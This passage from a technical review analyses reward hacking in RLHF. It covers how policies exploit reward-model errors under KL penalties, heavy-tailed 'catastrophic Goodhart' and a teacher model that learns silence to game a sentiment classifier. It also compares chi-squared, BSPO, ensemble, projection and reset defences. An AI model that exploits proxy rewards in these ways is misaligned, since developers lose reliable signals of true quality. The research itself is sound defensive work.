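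$$D = -\ln p = \ln\frac{\Delta}{\epsilon}$$

Making the reward model ten times more accurate on average therefore adds only 2.3 nats to the divergence needed for full exploitation. If each overrated response scores one point too high, full exploitation takes 4.6 nats when the average error is 0.01 and 9.2 nats when it is 0.0001. In Wang, Liu and Blanchet's PPO run, the divergence had reached 27 nats by the time the gold reward peaked.

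This is why low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy. The theorem on surrogates described earlier accounts for this by multiplying the variance of the error by the largest factor by which any response becomes more common. In this example that factor is $1/p$, which cancels the benefit of the error being rare.

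A harmful reward model can also do well in tests. In the earlier example of three responses, the reward model overrates a poor response that the reference policy produces 2% of the time. When two responses sampled from the reference policy differ in quality, the reward model picks the better one 96% of the time. Yet a policy that fully exploits the reward model gets almost no true reward while staying within $\ln 50$, or about 3.9 nats, of the reference policy.

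*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an even simpler, two-outcome example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable responses, even though the reward appeared to predict acceptability during training.

These are worst cases, and a policy may not produce the overrated responses. But training increases the probability of responses that score well, and overrated responses score better than they should, so training is more likely to expose the reward model's errors than random testing is.

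### When the reference policy is an imitation

The argument for staying close to the reference policy also assumes that this policy behaves acceptably. But it is trained to imitate human writing and may give some probability to things its human demonstrators would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that reinforcement learning can exploit this difference.

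Training a model to predict human text keeps relative entropy small only in the direction that averages over what humans wrote. Suppose people never perform some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches them. The divergence of the human policy from the imitator is then only $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. A policy that always performs the action has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the human policy. Relative entropy does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy close to a good imitator can be far from the people it imitates.

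Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then seeks reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so if the second program is $k$ bits longer, the imitator must give it about $2^{-k}$ times the weight of the first.

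A policy can then make the switch certain with a relative entropy of about $k\ln 2$ nats, which is the earlier $-\ln p$ with $p=2^{-k}$. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the relative entropy is about 13.9 nats. This amount does not depend on how careful the demonstrators were or how long the policy continues after the switch. More training data helps only by making the simplest event that has never happened harder to describe, and the theory implies that this happens extremely slowly.

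Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers also ran an experiment with a teacher and a student in conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, was both the student and the teacher's reference policy. They used PPO to train the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, as scored by a sentiment classifier. They built the teacher's policy so that its total divergence from the reference policy over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

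With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Short turns also left room for more turns, and so more rewards. The teacher used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. Staying silent after that used little of the budget, because Mixtral itself predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the teacher followed the same strategy less consistently.

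GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of transcript comparisons, and above the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. By the $-\ln p$ formula, 10 nats is enough to take a behaviour from about one in 22,000 conversations to every conversation. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat policy was further from human behaviour than its budget suggested.

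They then made the conversations longer without changing the total budget. This lowered the divergence per token, but silence did not become less common, and with the 20-nat budget it became more common. Average divergence per token can therefore be small even when a policy has changed completely after a few high-divergence tokens.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour that the imitator readily continues, but the theory concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, and silence was not simple for that reason. The researchers also discarded one of four 10-nat runs because its teacher had not learned to earn much reward. They still consider relative entropy safer than total variation, because a policy at a finite divergence cannot do anything that has zero probability under the reference policy. They object mainly to the reference policy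 rather than to relative entropy itself, and say it should rule out more than an ordinary imitator does.

### Heavy-tailed error

In each example so far, exploiting the reward model's errors requires some divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this requirement can vanish when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If such errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, some policy reaches that average proxy reward with arbitrarily small divergence.

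Suppose a reference response scores above $u$ with probability $1/u^2$, for $u$ of at least 1. The average score is 2, and responses that score above a threshold $t$ have an average score of $2t$. Now let a new policy take a share $q$ of its responses from above the threshold and the rest from below it, keeping the original proportions within each group. Responses above the threshold become $qt^2$ times more probable. For large $t$ and small $q$,

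$$\text{gain in proxy reward} \approx 2qt, \qquad D \approx q\big(\ln(qt^2)-1\big)$$

If $q = 1/\sqrt t$, the gain is about $2\sqrt t$ and the divergence is about $(1.5\ln t - 1)/\sqrt t$. As $t$ increases, the gain grows without limit while the divergence falls to zero.

| Threshold | Share of responses above it | Gain in proxy reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 200 | 0.128 |
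| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 20,000 | 0.003 |

The middle policy would satisfy even the 0.02-nat bound that earlier examples used for single updates. It behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time, so someone who read 100 of its responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

With a thinner tail, this does not work. If a response scores above $u$ with probability $e^{-u}$, the gain is about $qt$ and the divergence is about $q(t+\ln q-1)$. When the threshold is high, each extra point of gain requires close to one nat of divergence.

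Strengthening the penalty does not solve the heavy-tailed case, because the constant $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every $\beta$, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues can extend this result from distributions of scores to language models because a language model's reward depends only on the finished response, and a policy can in principle assign any probabilities to responses.

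If the true reward has light tails, a very small divergence keeps the policy's average true reward close to the reference policy's, as in the sub-Gaussian bound. Proxy reward can then rise without limit while true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It differs from the over-optimisation measured in experiments because average true reward need not fall.

### Light tails and independence

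Kwa and colleagues also prove a more favourable result for the case where true reward and proxy error are independent under the reference policy. The factor that the error adds to the optimal policy then favours good and bad responses equally, so it does not affect the distribution of true reward, which improves as the penalty weakens. If the tails are sufficiently light and true reward has no upper limit, average true reward grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

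For example, let true reward and error be normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4. At $\beta=1$, true reward rises by 1 point and proxy reward by 5, and the divergence is 2.5 nats. Halving $\beta$ doubles both gains and raises the divergence to 10 nats. In both cases a fifth of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law again.

Independence is a strong assumption, and apparently reasonable substitutes for it fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward again has a variance of 1. The error has a variance of 4 when true reward lies between −1 and 1, and the error is zero otherwise. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, and their tails are light. But only mediocre responses can have large errors, so a policy optimised for high scores favours mediocre responses with large positive errors over excellent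 ones. At $\beta=0.5$, average true reward is about 0.5, compared with 2 under independence, and it never exceeds 1 however weak the penalty is.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, but one test was consistent with light tails. The Llama texts are the more relevant sample, because no developer would use a random-token generator as a reference policy.

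Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed too. Sampling is also likely to miss very rare responses, since a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in a million responses. The targeted search for high-scoring strings went further into the tail and found nothing that would make catastrophic Goodhart practical, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

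A defender of relative entropy can add that the theorem proves only that certain policies exist, and training would still have to find them. In the example above, the reference policy scores above one million once in a trillion responses. The highest score in ten million samples from it would typically be only a few thousand. Training could build on that response and find higher-scoring ones later, but scores in the thousands would stand out in a log where the average is 2. Kwa and colleagues themselves describe the low-divergence policies as one family among many that score well, and expect that reward and divergence would more likely grow together in ordinary penalised training.

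The theorem also does not apply to bounded rewards. A model with a limited context can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards are always technically bounded, but this helps only if the bound is reasonably small. If scores span a range of one million points, Pinsker's inequality still allows a gain of 100,000 points at 0.02 nats. Developers can clip the scores, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this creates a new error when the true reward has heavy tails. For instance, clipping a trading system's profits would remove its incentive to avoid enormous losses.

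Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested the effect of heavier-tailed rewards in practice. They agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on these scores, using GRPO and a relative-entropy penalty of strength 1. The change preserves the order of the responses, so the reward model misranks pairs of responses no more often than before.

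With the altered scores, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy diverged, while proxy reward generally kept rising. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to occasional extreme scores that dominate the updates, and note that a concentrated change in behaviour can add little relative entropy. The alteration also spread the scores out while the penalty strength stayed the same, so heavier tails may not explain the whole effect. Still, the experiment shows that predicting what will happen under a given penalty requires knowing the scale of the reward model's scores as well as its ranking accuracy.

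Guarantees for penalised training tend to rely on assumptions that exclude the problem. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves limits on regret when the model of the reward is imperfect, but it assumes that noise is light-tailed and that the model's error is bounded at every point. It leaves heavy tails, and errors measured only on what the policy does, to future work.

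Heavy tails are not needed to explain the over-optimisation already measured. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in ordinary training, even though today's reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true reward are not independent, because selecting for high error may also select for features that make responses worse. Clipping the scores would not remove that dependence, and Moya and colleagues proved limits on penalties that apply even when rewards are only 0 or 1.

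## Other constraints proposed in place of relative entropy

A rare behaviour can become common with only a small increase in relative entropy, and the size of the increase does not depend on whether the reward model scores that behaviour correctly. Some proposed replacements penalise rare responses more heavily, or confine the policy to text like the reward model's training data. Others correct the reward, or restrict the directions in which training can move the policy's weights. Each requires some information about the reward model's errors, and this information is often hard to get.

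### Chi-squared divergence

Where relative entropy averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, then subtracts 1 so that identical policies score zero:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

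If training raises the share of responses showing a behaviour from $p$ to $q$ and changes nothing else, the chi-squared divergence from the original policy is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$. When a rare behaviour becomes universal, this is about $1/p$, whereas relative entropy is only $-\ln p$.

| Change in share of responses | Relative entropy (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 1.61 | 24 |
| One in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
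| One in a million to 50% | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| One in a trillion to 0.1% | 0.02 | 1,000,000 |

The last row is the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, in which a policy gained 2,000 points of proxy reward with almost no relative entropy.

A chi-squared penalty restrains rare behaviours in a way that a larger coefficient on relative entropy cannot reproduce. To reach half of all responses, a behaviour that starts in one in a million responses needs three times the score lead of one that starts in 1% under a relative-entropy penalty, but about 10,000 times the lead under a chi-squared penalty. Neither ratio depends on the penalty's coefficient.

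Chi-squared also gives a simple limit on the proxy gap. Let $e(y)$ be the proxy error, with average $\bar e$ and standard deviation $\sigma_e$ under the reference policy. The growth in the gap is

$$g(\pi)-g(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)(e-\bar e)\right]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

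$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})| \le \sigma_e\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

This limit requires only that the error have a finite standard deviation, which many heavy-tailed errors do, whereas the relative-entropy version required every exponential moment of the error to be finite. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million exploit earns one undeserved point, so the standard deviation is 0.001. Raising the exploit to half of all responses makes the square-root term 500. The bound is the product of the two, 0.5 points, which is exactly how much the gap grows.

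Developers could estimate $\sigma_e$ by having trusted judges rate a sample of reference responses. Suppose they check 10,000, find no overrated response, and know that no error can exceed one point. The rate of overrated responses is then probably below 3 in 10,000, so $\sigma_e$ is probably below about 0.017. At a chi-squared divergence of 100, the gap could then grow by at most 0.17 points. The argument fails without a cap on the size of errors, because a one-in-a-million response overrated by 1,000 points would raise $\sigma_e$ to 1 and probably not appear in the sample.

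Chi-squared limits are also very strict. A policy at relative entropy $D$ has a chi-squared divergence of at least $e^D-1$, which is about 22,000 at 10 nats and more than 500 billion at the 27 nats where gold reward peaked in the PPO run described earlier. If the errors are normally distributed, relative entropy gives a much tighter bound on the increase in average error at 27 nats, 7.3 standard deviations compared with more than 700,000. Keeping chi-squared below 100 would stop a policy before about 4.6 nats. Small changes of wording can quickly exceed that limit, because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies from token to token while relative entropy adds. A shift of 0.01 nats at each of 500 tokens gives a relative entropy of 5 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 20,000.

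A chi-squared constraint also doesn't help much against errors on common responses. In Wahi's example, the proxy overrates the most common response, which is worthless, and a policy can give that response every time with a chi-squared divergence of only 1.

### Correlated proxies

A developer might not know the size of the errors but still know that the proxy broadly tracks the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a guarantee on this weaker knowledge in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, measured on the reference policy's behaviour, is $r>0$. They define reward hacking as getting less true reward than the reference policy.

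Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let $z$ be the gain in proxy reward. Their theorem states that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(z-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, then applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder. Improvement is certain whenever $z$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

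Best-of-$n$ sampling shows how demanding that condition is. Its chi-squared divergence is $n^2/(2n-1)-1$ when no two scores tie, and its gain in proxy reward is known for normally distributed scores. The last column gives the correlation above which the theorem guarantees improvement.

| Samples | Chi-squared | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
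| 16 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 49 | 2.51 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

A moderately good reward model is enough for light optimisation, but at 1,000 samples the reward model has to be almost perfect. The guarantee also concerns the average over all prompts, so a reward model that rewards flattery on a minority of them, like those Shapira and colleagues tested, could still correlate well with true reward overall.

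The theorem leaves some of the guaranteed gain uncounted. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and work out the worst of them for a given policy. Their lower bound is

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; r z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}$$

With $r=0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.8, compared with 0.5 from the earlier theorem. At a divergence of 2, the guarantees are nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, so the new one can guarantee a larger improvement, but only for policies that the earlier theorem already guaranteed would improve.

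Training then maximises the worst-case reward. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's method, and steadier results as the true correlation varied. The developer still has to choose $r$, and setting it too high makes the guarantee false, while setting it too low makes the policy too conservative. The correlation does not constrain the reward for behaviour that the reference policy never produces, so the worst-case reward for such behaviour can be arbitrarily bad.

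Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With each penalty at its best strength, the median score over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with relative entropy. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the relative-entropy runs, which was 0.27. Chi-squared was more consistent between runs and worked over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more to a developer who cannot measure true reward while tuning.

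Larger gains came from penalising differences in how often the two policies visit each state, instead of differences in their choices in each state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at every step saved money, which the proxy rewarded, but eventually left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the choices did not improve on the reference policy, whether they used chi-squared or relative entropy. Penalties on visits to states and actions cut the loss by about a third with either measure. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response and stops, but they could differ for agents that act over many turns.

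### Why a straight line is safer than an exponential

A positive correlation is worth more under a chi-squared penalty because of the shape of the optimal policy. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, and $\bar r$ for the reference policy's average score, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(1+\frac{\hat r(y)-\bar r}{2\beta}\right)$$

as long as the penalty is strong enough to keep every probability positive. Probabilities rise in a straight line with the score, where relative entropy makes them rise exponentially. The change in true reward is then exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)/(2\beta)$. If the proxy and the true reward correlate positively under the reference policy, true reward must rise, and a few extreme scores cannot reverse the result.

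In the earlier example of three responses, a good one and a worthless one start out equally common, and a rare worthless one gets the highest score. Average true reward peaks at 0.71 under a relative-entropy penalty and at 0.92 under a chi-squared penalty with $\beta=0.265$. The chi-squared peak is higher because the policy can drop the common worthless response before the probability of the rare one exceeds 8%. True reward still falls to zero as the penalty is weakened further, so someone has to find the $\beta$ that gives the peak.

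Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to preference data without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, replaces the $\ln z$ in DPO's loss, where $z=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $z+\ln z$, which corresponds to penalising both chi-squared divergence and relative entropy. If rewards span a range $R$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about $1+R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under relative entropy alone. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, those factors are roughly 11 and 22,000.

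Their guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi'$. With $n$ preference comparisons and a penalty tuned for $\pi'$, the trained policy's true reward falls short of that of $\pi'$ by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C=1+\chi^2(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The method can therefore match any policy that the data cover well. The proof uses a version of the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for differences between pairs of responses, which suits preference data because comparisons give information only about differences in reward.

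In one example from Huang and colleagues, a safe response worth 0.5 makes up half the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$. The data may well contain neither, and the fitted reward can then score the worthless one above the better one. When this happens and $n=1{,}000$, a policy trained with the best strength of relative-entropy penalty gives the safe response about 94% of the time. The χPO policy at $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ gives it about 99% of the time and the worthless one about 0.8%. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no strength of relative-entropy penalty does well.

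The guarantee is weak when excellent responses are rare. A policy that always gives a response with a starting probability of one in a million has $C$ equal to a million, so matching it could take a very large number of comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that the network can represent the ideal penalised policy. The best $\beta$ depends on the true rewards of the candidate policies, so Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data.

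### Staying where the reward model has data

Rarity under the reference policy is only a proxy for whether a text is unlike the reward model's training data. When the comparisons in that data include answers from other models, they can contain text that the reference policy would rarely produce. Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), the method of Dai and colleagues, therefore models the reward model's training data directly.

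One method keeps the reward model's original language-modelling output and trains it to predict the next token in the preference data while also training the score. A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001. During reinforcement learning, the critic assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. The policy can move any distance from where it started, provided that each token remains plausible given the preference data.

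The proxy reward model was more accurate on supported responses than on unsupported ones. In one PPO run, it agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported responses and 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. The figures were 71.6% and 62.3% in one repeat, and 74.8% and 59.0% in the other. Unsupported tokens became much more frequent as the runs over-optimised.

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with reference penalties of several strengths. Gold reward kept rising under BSPO at relative entropies beyond the point where it had begun to fall in the penalised runs. This is direct evidence that a policy far from the reference can be safe when a nearer one is not. The setting favoured the method, because the preference data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of many models' answers, while the policy started from the weaker Alpaca-7B. Good responses could therefore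 be far from the policy's starting point and still resemble the reward model's training data.

In a further test with GPT-4o as the judge, the BSPO policy beat the initial model in 57.5% of comparisons at step 79 and 61.5% at step 158. Ordinary PPO's win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8% over the same steps.

Results for BSPO were less favourable in the independent experiments by Wang, Liu and Blanchet described earlier. Its gold reward peaked at 0.96 above the starting value, at 42 nats, compared with peaks of 1.20 for plain PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. However, BSPO is mainly meant to prevent a later decline in gold reward, which peak reward does not measure.

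An idealised version of BSPO is proven to improve steadily until it reaches the best supported policy according to the reward model. The proof assumes that scores on supported responses are right, although the proxy disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of those comparisons. Flattery and padding consist of ordinary tokens, so the method permits them wherever the preference data contain them. The method is also sensitive to its threshold. Values from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked, but improvement was slower at 0.001 and at 0.0000001.

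BSPO requires the reward model's training data, which developers normally have, but it does not require them to measure the reward model's errors. That makes it one of the more practical proposals, but it addresses only errors that come from unfamiliar text.

### Correcting the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet regard the reference penalty as a last resort and change the reward instead. They assume that, for each prompt, the true scores may differ from the proxy's by up to $\delta$ points in total, divided in any way among the possible responses. They then look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the largest amount by which another policy could beat it under any true scores within that limit.

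The most damaging error adds all $\delta$ points to the single response with the highest value of $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$. This response already scores well but has a low probability under the policy, so the policy would miss most of its benefit. The optimal policy therefore shares probability among the highest-scoring responses. For three responses scoring 3, 2.5 and 1, it assigns probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% when $\delta=1$, and 54%, 42% and 4% when $\delta=4$.

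In training, this becomes a small bonus added to GRPO's usual reward. The method's soft version, which spreads the bonus over several sampled responses, reached a peak gold reward of 1.43 at 32 nats, the highest of the nine methods that Wang, Liu and Blanchet compared. A version that gave the whole bonus to one response reached 1.17. A more conventional robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising regret, reached 0.79.

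None of the nine methods in the main comparison used a reference penalty, so these results do not show that correcting the reward works better than penalising divergence from a reference. The correction also contains no information about which responses the reward model overrates. It protects against neglecting a good response, and it limits exploitation only by keeping the policy from putting all its probability on the top-scoring response. As $\delta$ grows, the ideal policy approaches equal probability for every possible response, so a language model would produce gibberish, much as with the entropy floor in MORE. Sampling from the current policy keeps the practical algorithm away from that extreme.

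Choosing $\delta$ also requires knowledge of the true reward. The researchers scored a pilot set of responses with both the proxy and a stronger reward model to set a starting value for $\delta$, and tuned the other settings against the stronger model on held-out prompts. They then increased $\delta$ in proportion to the policy's relative entropy from the initial model, reasoning that reward errors typically grow as the policy drifts. Relative entropy therefore still determines how far to distrust the proxy, even though the objective doesn't penalise it.

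### Penalties on uncertainty

If developers could tell which scores were unreliable, they could discount just those. A common way to try is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Cautious versions take the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{cautious}}(y) = \mathrm{mean}_i\,\hat r_i(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\,\hat r_i(y)$$

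Disagreement among reward models shows that the data leave a score uncertain, but the models can also agree on a wrong score. In a hypothetical example, four reward models give a padded answer scores of 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, and give an original correct solution scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean, with $\lambda=1$, leaves the padded answer with 5.04 and the solution with 0.5. Models trained on the same annotators' choices can easily agree in this way because they can share the annotators' biases.

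Experimental results are mixed. Dai and colleagues trained policies against ensembles of four reward models and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not reliably prevent it. They attribute this to errors that all four models share. In their test with GPT-4o, taking the lowest score kept the policy stable. The policy's win rate against the initial model was 53.2% at step 79 and 51.8% at step 158, better than PPO but well below BSPO. Wang, Liu and Blanchet found that subtracting the variance gave a peak gold reward of 1.00 and simple averaging gave 0.94, both below plain PPO.

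GARDO, which He and colleagues developed for image generators, applies the reference penalty only to samples whose scores look unreliable because different reward models disagree about them. A novel image that the reward models agree on can then become common without a penalty, but so can an exploit that they all score too highly, so the method needs reward models whose mistakes differ. Developers can encourage this by using models trained on different data, but they can confirm it only by checking some of the agreed scores against human judgement.

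### Limiting the direction of updates

These proposals all act on responses or their scores, whereas Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, act on the weights. They compared the main direction of the weight changes at step 20 with that at step 80, both in a run that exploited a loophole and in one that did not. In the clean run, the two directions had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average was roughly 0.2 lower in the run that exploited the loophole, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

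Their method starts with a few steps of supervised training on clean examples. A singular value decomposition of the resulting weight changes picks out the $K$ directions that account for most of the change in each layer's output. Let the columns of $U$ be those directions, and let the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ hold their relative importance. Reinforcement learning then replaces each gradient $G$ with

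$$G' = U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

which discards the part of the update that lies outside the trusted directions. This is a different restriction from the gradient regularisation of Ackermann and colleagues, which discourages large gradients whichever way they point.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 24,000 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured true reward on versions of the problems without it. All the runs, including the ordinary one, used a weak reference penalty of 0.001.

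| Method | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps by using the loophole. With one trusted direction, the policy did not reach that level in 400 steps. With five or ten, it avoided the loophole until about step 200. More directions gave a higher peak but shorter protection, so choosing $K$ involves a trade-off much like choosing a penalty strength.

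The projection limits the direction in which the weights move but not how far they move, so it could be combined with either an update bound or a reference bound. It requires examples known to be free of the exploit, rather than an estimate of the proxy error. Such examples are easy to find for mathematics with a planted loophole, but for a learned reward model, developers would have to know that their demonstrations did not contain the habits it overrates, such as flattery or padding. If the demonstrations did contain them, the trusted directions could include changes that make those habits more common. Deng and colleagues tested one kind of loophole on one model, and it is an open question whether exploiting a learned reward model also turns the weights in a recognisably different direction.

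## Moving the reference policy, with and without new preference labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the route it took. The reference penalty therefore worked like early stopping, and a developer could only choose where to stop. Later experiments show that the route can matter. Moving the reference policy during training can raise true reward without new human judgements, though not reliably. Fresh judgements of the current policy's responses help more, because they let developers refit the reward model.

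### Reference resets

With reference resets, training runs in rounds, and the penalty in each round measures divergence from the previous round's final policy. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs on reasoning problems, uses resets to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward. Ackermann and colleagues applied resets to RLHF, usually every 200 gradient steps.

In theory, resets gain nothing, because the composition rule derived earlier shows that $i$ exact rounds with a penalty of strength $\beta$ lead to the same policy as one round with a penalty of strength $\beta/i$. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

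| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With resets, the smaller Pythia model beat the larger one trained with a fixed reference. In a plot of gold reward against total divergence, resets also outperformed every fixed penalty strength tried on the smaller model, so total divergence does not determine true reward. On the larger Qwen model, however, resets made almost no difference.

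A little algebra shows where the theory and the experiments part. Let $\pi_{i-1}$ be the policy at the end of the previous round. The objective in round $i$ can be rewritten with the original reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\hat r + \beta\ln\frac{\pi_{i-1}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

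A reset is therefore equivalent to keeping the original reference and adding a bonus for responses that earlier rounds made more probable. If those rounds reached their exact optima, the bonus is $(i-1)\hat r$ plus a constant, so the reward model's score is multiplied by $i$, which is equivalent to dividing the penalty by $i$.

Real networks learn only part of what the reward model favours, and the bonus covers only what they learned. Suppose an odd response scores 5 points more than ordinary ones, but four rounds of training with resets have not made it any more common. Under a fixed penalty of $\beta/5$, its 5-point lead would have the same effect as a 25-point lead under a penalty of $\beta$. In the fifth round with resets, the penalty is $\beta$ and the lead still counts as only 5 points.

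Ackermann and colleagues also ran a version that kept the original reference and lowered the penalty to $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round had converged exactly, this version and resets would have produced the same policies. The lowered penalty did better than a constant one but worse than resets. They attribute this to resets keeping the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, which a weaker penalty towards the original reference does not do.

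### Flat optima and accurate rewards

Their fuller explanation depends on long training between resets. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the policy's gradient jumped after each reset and proxy reward rose quickly. As training continued after the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the optimum became flatter, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses, as measured by the Bradley–Terry loss with gold labels. The researchers measured flatness by perturbing the weights 32 times and recording the largest fall in proxy reward. Longer intervals between resets generally gave more gold reward at a given divergence, but an interval of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use.

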